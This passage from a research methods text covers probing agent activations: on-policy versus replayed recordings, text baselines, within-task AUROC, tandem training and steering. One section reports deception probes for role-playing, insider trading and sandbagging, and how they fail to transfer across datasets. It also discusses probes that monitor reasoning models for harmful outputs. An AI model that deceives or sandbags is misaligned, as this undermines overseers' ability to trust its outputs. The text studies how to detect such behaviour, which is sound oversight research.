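A researcher who has recorded the same checkpoint both ways can train one probe on each recording and test each probe on both recordings. The scores show whether each recording contains the variable and whether a probe trained on one recording works on the other. The accuracies below are invented examples for a variable with two equally common values.

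| What the probe learned from | Tested on the agent's own runs | Tested on the donor's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, agent's own runs | 90% | 58% |
| Activations, donor's runs | 72% | 80% |
| Inputs only, same kind of run as the test | 70% | 68% |
| Activations of an untrained network, same kind of run as the test | 64% | 66% |

The 90% shows that a probe can read the variable while the agent acts for itself. The information is still there during replay, because a probe trained on the donor's runs reaches 80% on them. The first probe may have scored only 58% on replay because it learned a direction that the network does not use there. It may also have relied on something else, such as the agent's location, that predicts the variable only on the agent's own routes. Retraining it on episodes matched for location would test the second explanation. The 72% is weak evidence of a shared encoding,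 because a probe trained only on the inputs gets 70%.

A probe trained on both recordings might score well on each. That would be useful for monitoring, but it would not prove that both encode the variable in the same way. If the variable moves the activations in one direction during the agent's own runs and in a perpendicular direction during replay, a linear probe can read it in both recordings by using the sum of the two directions.

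As with any probe, the training and test steps must come from different episodes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question for this reason. All attempts at the same task should be in the same set, either training or test, and an original run should be in the same set as any replay of it.

The input-only probe should receive the same history as the network and be about as flexible as the probe on activations. In principle, activations can't contain more information about the variable than the complete inputs, because a deterministic network computes them from those inputs. A higher score from activations means the network has put the information into a form that a simple probe can read. The untrained network shows how much of this comes from the architecture alone, as in Wijmans and colleagues' test of the blind agent's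 map.

### How well probes transfer

A probe can score well on new examples from its own dataset and fail on another dataset. In a recent test, a researcher trained deception probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets that covered role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset and 0.468 across datasets.

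The average across datasets hides a consistent reversal. Probes trained on role-playing scored only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. Reversing their rankings would raise the scores to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to do this would require labelled examples from the new dataset.

This test did not isolate the effect of who wrote the text, because a 70-billion-parameter model wrote every response and all five small models processed supplied text. The datasets also differ in format. Role-playing uses free dialogue, while sandbagging uses multiple-choice answers. To isolate the effect of authorship, a researcher would need each model's own responses to the same prompts.

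Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, came closer. They trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's final response would be harmful. Some probes learned from existing messages, either alone or inside a template that asked the model about them. Others learned from the model's own reasoning. The researchers tested every probe on the model's own runs, which corresponds to the left column of the table above. These are average AUROCs across seven models, calculated from their results:

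| Training data | Probe combines the whole text | Probe reads the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Existing messages in a template | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Existing messages alone | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| The model's own reasoning | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Training on supplied text lowered the probe's score by 0.02 to 0.04 when the probe combined the whole text, but by 0.07 to 0.15 when it used only the last token. Whether supplied text is good enough for training therefore depends partly on how the probe uses the activations. It also depends on the model. For the largest Gemma model, training on the template lowered the score by 0.12 even when the probe used the whole text.

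Chrabąszcz and colleagues also asked other language models to predict the outcome from the written reasoning. The best of these judges scored 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the model under study, while probes trained on that model's own reasoning scored 0.93 to 0.97. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, and the judges were general-purpose models. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

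### Probes that predict success or failure

A text baseline is especially important for probes that predict whether an agent will fail. Failed runs often contain error messages and repeated commands, so a probe may be detecting only what the transcript already shows.

Kaur, Padhi et al. (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, trained a Llama-2 model to act in two text simulations and probed its activations at each step. The probes were 100% accurate at step 2 on familiar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, and 95% accurate in ALFWorld. The main results don't include a text-only classifier. In ScienceWorld, the agent always answers "OK" at step 1, so by step 2 it has done very little that could distinguish a good run from a bad one, and the probe may only be detecting which tasks are hard. The test sets also appear to be small, since every ALFWorld accuracy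 is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test cases.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probed coding agents' activations for whether the current program passed its tests. The AUROC reached 0.83, and probes could predict the program's status better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. With shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which shows that the probe was not just fitting noise. This control cannot show whether the probe relied on test results already in the transcript. The typical run also had 52 steps but only two edits, so the program was often unchanged 25 steps later, which may explain some of the look-ahead.

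Other studies compared their probes with predictors that did not use hidden states. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the length of the text, the probability of the agent's actions and the number of earlier error messages. *Claim Laundering* (2026) used a text classifier on descriptions of phone screens. Two papers tested models outside agent tasks. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used eleven features of the written reasoning, and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the length of the prompt.

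| Study | AUROC from hidden states | Comparison without hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Up to 0.86 in the first round | Barely above chance in the first round |
| *Claim Laundering* | 0.77–0.80 | 0.59 |
| *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* | 0.81 | 0.77–0.78 |
| *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* | 0.88 | 0.66 |

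The size of the advantage depends on the baseline. It is only 0.03 to 0.04 over the eleven text features, and prompt length is a much weaker baseline than a classifier that uses the whole prompt. In *Claim Laundering*, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63 when it was trained on synthetic templates and tested on descriptions of real screens.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Even a good text baseline can't show whether a probe detects failing runs or recognises hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, although it uses no information about individual runs.

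The ten failures and ten successes form 100 failure-success pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly, all of them between a failure on the hard task and a success on the easy one. It gets one pair wrong and ties on the 18 pairs from the same task. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each task, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

In general, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

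AUROC (all runs) = w · AUROC (within tasks) + (1 − w) · AUROC (between tasks)

With hundreds of tasks, w is very small. It was below 0.07% in the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, so the overall score contained almost no information about whether a predictor could tell a good run from a bad run of the same task.

They then probed hidden states from Silva and colleagues' collection, which has ten runs for each of 500 tasks. They replayed each run's exact tokens through the model that had produced it, so the recordings were on-policy. After one to ten turns, the average AUROC within tasks was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Probes on the same states identified the code repository almost perfectly. For one of the models, three simple measures of length beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09 across all runs, but also scored only 0.50 within tasks.

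This does not refute the 0.83 that Silva and colleagues reported. They probed the state of the current program throughout the run, whereas Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the run's final result from its first few turns. Scoring the current-program probe within each task would show how much of the 0.83 comes from task difficulty.

Ruan and colleagues kept all the runs of a task on the same side of the split. This prevents a probe from memorising individual tasks, but it can still learn which kinds of task are hard. Their surface features leave out the task's wording, so a predictor using those features can't learn this as well as the probe can. Each task has four or eight runs, so the existing data could provide a within-task score. That score might well be above chance, because their agents were small and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found failures easier to predict in weaker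 agents. Failures also became easier to predict later in a run. For one group of coding agents, the score of a predictor that used only observable behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, on the same set of runs.

The researcher should test after a set number of turns rather than a fraction of the run, because stopping at 25% of a run reveals its final length. In one reconstruction of an earlier predictor, this leak raised the AUROC from 0.566 to 0.630.

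*Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) aligned recordings by turn because failed runs were longer. It found that hidden states reversed direction from one turn to the next more often in failed runs. But the agents also acted differently in failed and successful runs. In an airline task, 29.2% of three-action sequences from successful runs included a transfer to a human, compared with 7.5% from failed runs. Comparing turns with the same recent actions would show whether the geometry provides information beyond the agent's visible actions.

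### Four patterns during training

Suppose a researcher records several checkpoints both ways, training a new probe for each recording of each checkpoint. If both scores rise across checkpoints, the simplest explanation is that training strengthened the encoding. But the donor may also have become more familiar to the later checkpoints, which the fit check would reveal, or the network may now encode everything more clearly, including variables irrelevant to the task. To test these alternatives, the researcher can repeat the replay with a donor that resembles the early checkpoint and track an irrelevant variable, such as the colour of a distant wall that never affects the reward. If the score for the variable of interest rises with both donors and the score for the irrelevant one does not, the case for a specific improvement is much stronger.

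When only the on-policy score rises, better behaviour may fully explain the rise. The network may also have learned an encoding that appears only in situations the donor never reaches, or one that the replay hides. The researcher can run the early checkpoint on the late checkpoint's trajectories. If it scores as high as the late checkpoint, the new inputs are enough to explain the rise. A low score is harder to interpret because those trajectories may be unfamiliar to the early checkpoint, so the next step is to test for hidden encodings. The researcher can also train a probe on the inputs alone. If its score rises as much as the score from activations, the rise gives no evidence of a better encoding.

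If only the prescribed score rises, the on-policy score may have had no room to improve. In the T-maze, a location-only network already scores perfectly on its own routes, so learning to remember the signal can raise only its score on coin-toss routes. Scripted routes that break the correlation remove this ceiling. The late agent's narrower behaviour could also hide a real improvement because the variable varies less, which can be tested by matching the variable's range across checkpoints. Another possible explanation is that the donor fits the later checkpoints better.

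If neither score rises and both are high, the network may have encoded the variable well from the start. If both are low, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, or a linear probe may be unable to read the encoding. The researcher can check that the method works by probing the same activations for something the network certainly encodes, such as the blind agent's collisions. Harder inputs in the on-policy recording can also cancel out an improvement in the network, and the crossed design would show this.

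Two flat scores may reflect too little data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that, with a standard error of 0.0193, they had an 80% chance of detecting a within-task AUROC of 0.554. A comparison between two checkpoints is less sensitive. If each score has that standard error and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.027, and a rise must be about 0.076 to have the same chance of being detected.

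### Why the weights changed

A change in activations on fixed inputs shows that the weights changed, but not why. Liu and Borisyuk, for example, concluded that using a landmark strengthens its encoding more than seeing it often. But agents that use a landmark also see different things during training from agents that don't, so replaying one route afterwards cannot separate the effect of using the landmark from the effect of what the agents saw.

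An older method can separate them. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same Atari games. One network chose the actions, and the other learned from the same batches of data in the same order but never influenced them. They called this tandem training. The idea came from a 1963 experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled its movements developed normal vision.

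The passive network usually played much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in over 75% of situations, averaged across 57 games. In another version, both networks started with the weights of a trained agent. The researchers froze the active copy and let the passive one keep learning from the active copy's play. The passive copy's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

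Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the passive network's weaker performance mainly to actions that the active agent rarely takes. The passive network can overestimate the value of such an action, and the data contain too few examples to correct it. If the active network overestimated the action, the agent would try it and the network would learn from the result. When the active agent acted more randomly during training, the passive network's performance came closer to the active network's.

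Earlier comparisons of active and passive networks measured game scores and estimated values, not representations. To study how networks represent landmarks, a researcher could train an active network in Liu and Borisyuk's maze, train a passive network on the active one's data, and then replay the same route to both. If both encode the landmark equally well, control over the data was not necessary for learning it. If only the active network does, its control probably mattered. The experiment needs several pairs, because two networks that start from different random weights can differ by chance. DQN would be a better choice than PPO because the passive network has to learn from another agent's data.

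### When an agent does not use what it encodes

G. and Lindsey's steering tests showed that a direction can encode a variable and still have little effect on a model's output. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for a similar gap between what agents built on three language models encode and what they choose to do. The two tasks were crossing a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles and shopping on a simulated website. The researchers probed activations recorded before the model chose its action to test whether they encoded which action was better. On the grid, the better action left the shortest known route to the goal. In the shop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on each product from 40 sampled continuations.

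| | Agent chose worse, probe correct | Agent chose better, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34–58% of decisions | 0.1–2% |
| Shop | 40–44% of decisions | 8–13% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of actions but often fail to use it. The probe did well even where an obstacle made the straight-line distance misleading. But the prompt on the grid lists every obstacle the agent has found, and the probe was trained on correct answers from 1,200 maps, so it may have learned to compute the value itself from a map encoded in the activations. On the grid, they compared the probe with a fixed distance rule that had no training. A probe trained on the listed map, without the model's activations, would be a stronger baseline.

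They also tried to change the agent's choices by moving its activations along the probe's direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent. They then measured how activations naturally differ when one action is worth more than another, and added that difference to the activations instead. This shifted the agent's preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. When the probe guided this intervention, one model's success rate on the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and another model's average reward in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The direction that best reveals a variable therefore does not always control behaviour, and showing that an agent uses an encoding requires intervening while the agent is acting.

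### Matching claims to recordings

| Claim | Recordings needed | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read X while the agent acts | On-policy | Input-only probe and untrained network |
| Training changed the response to the same inputs | Prescribed, with the same record for every checkpoint | Several donors and the fit check |
| Training strengthened the encoding of X in normal use | Both, in a crossed design | Input-only probe at each checkpoint |
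| The network remembers X instead of inferring it from its route | Prescribed, on routes independent of X | Train and test the probe on such routes |
| The network encodes its own plan | On-policy, with several continuations from each saved point | Compare situations with the same current input |
| The author of a transcript affects the encoding | Own and supplied transcripts with matched content | Change the wording and the plan separately |
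| A probe can detect a failing run | On-policy, with several runs of each task | Within-task AUROC and a text baseline |
| Controlling the data caused the encoding | Prescribed, after tandem training | Several pairs of networks |
| The agent uses X to choose actions | On-policy, with an intervention | Equally large changes in other directions |

A report of either kind of recording should include:

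- who or what chose the actions, and how far each donor had been through training;
- the starting states, the random seeds, and whether the agent sampled its actions;
- the largest error when a checkpoint replays its own record, and how well each donor fits each checkpoint;
- the number of tasks, episodes and separately trained networks, and which of these the split and the error bars use;
- every cell of the train-and-test table, with both baselines;
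- any episodes left out, and the rule for leaving them out;
- the smallest change that the data could reliably have detected.
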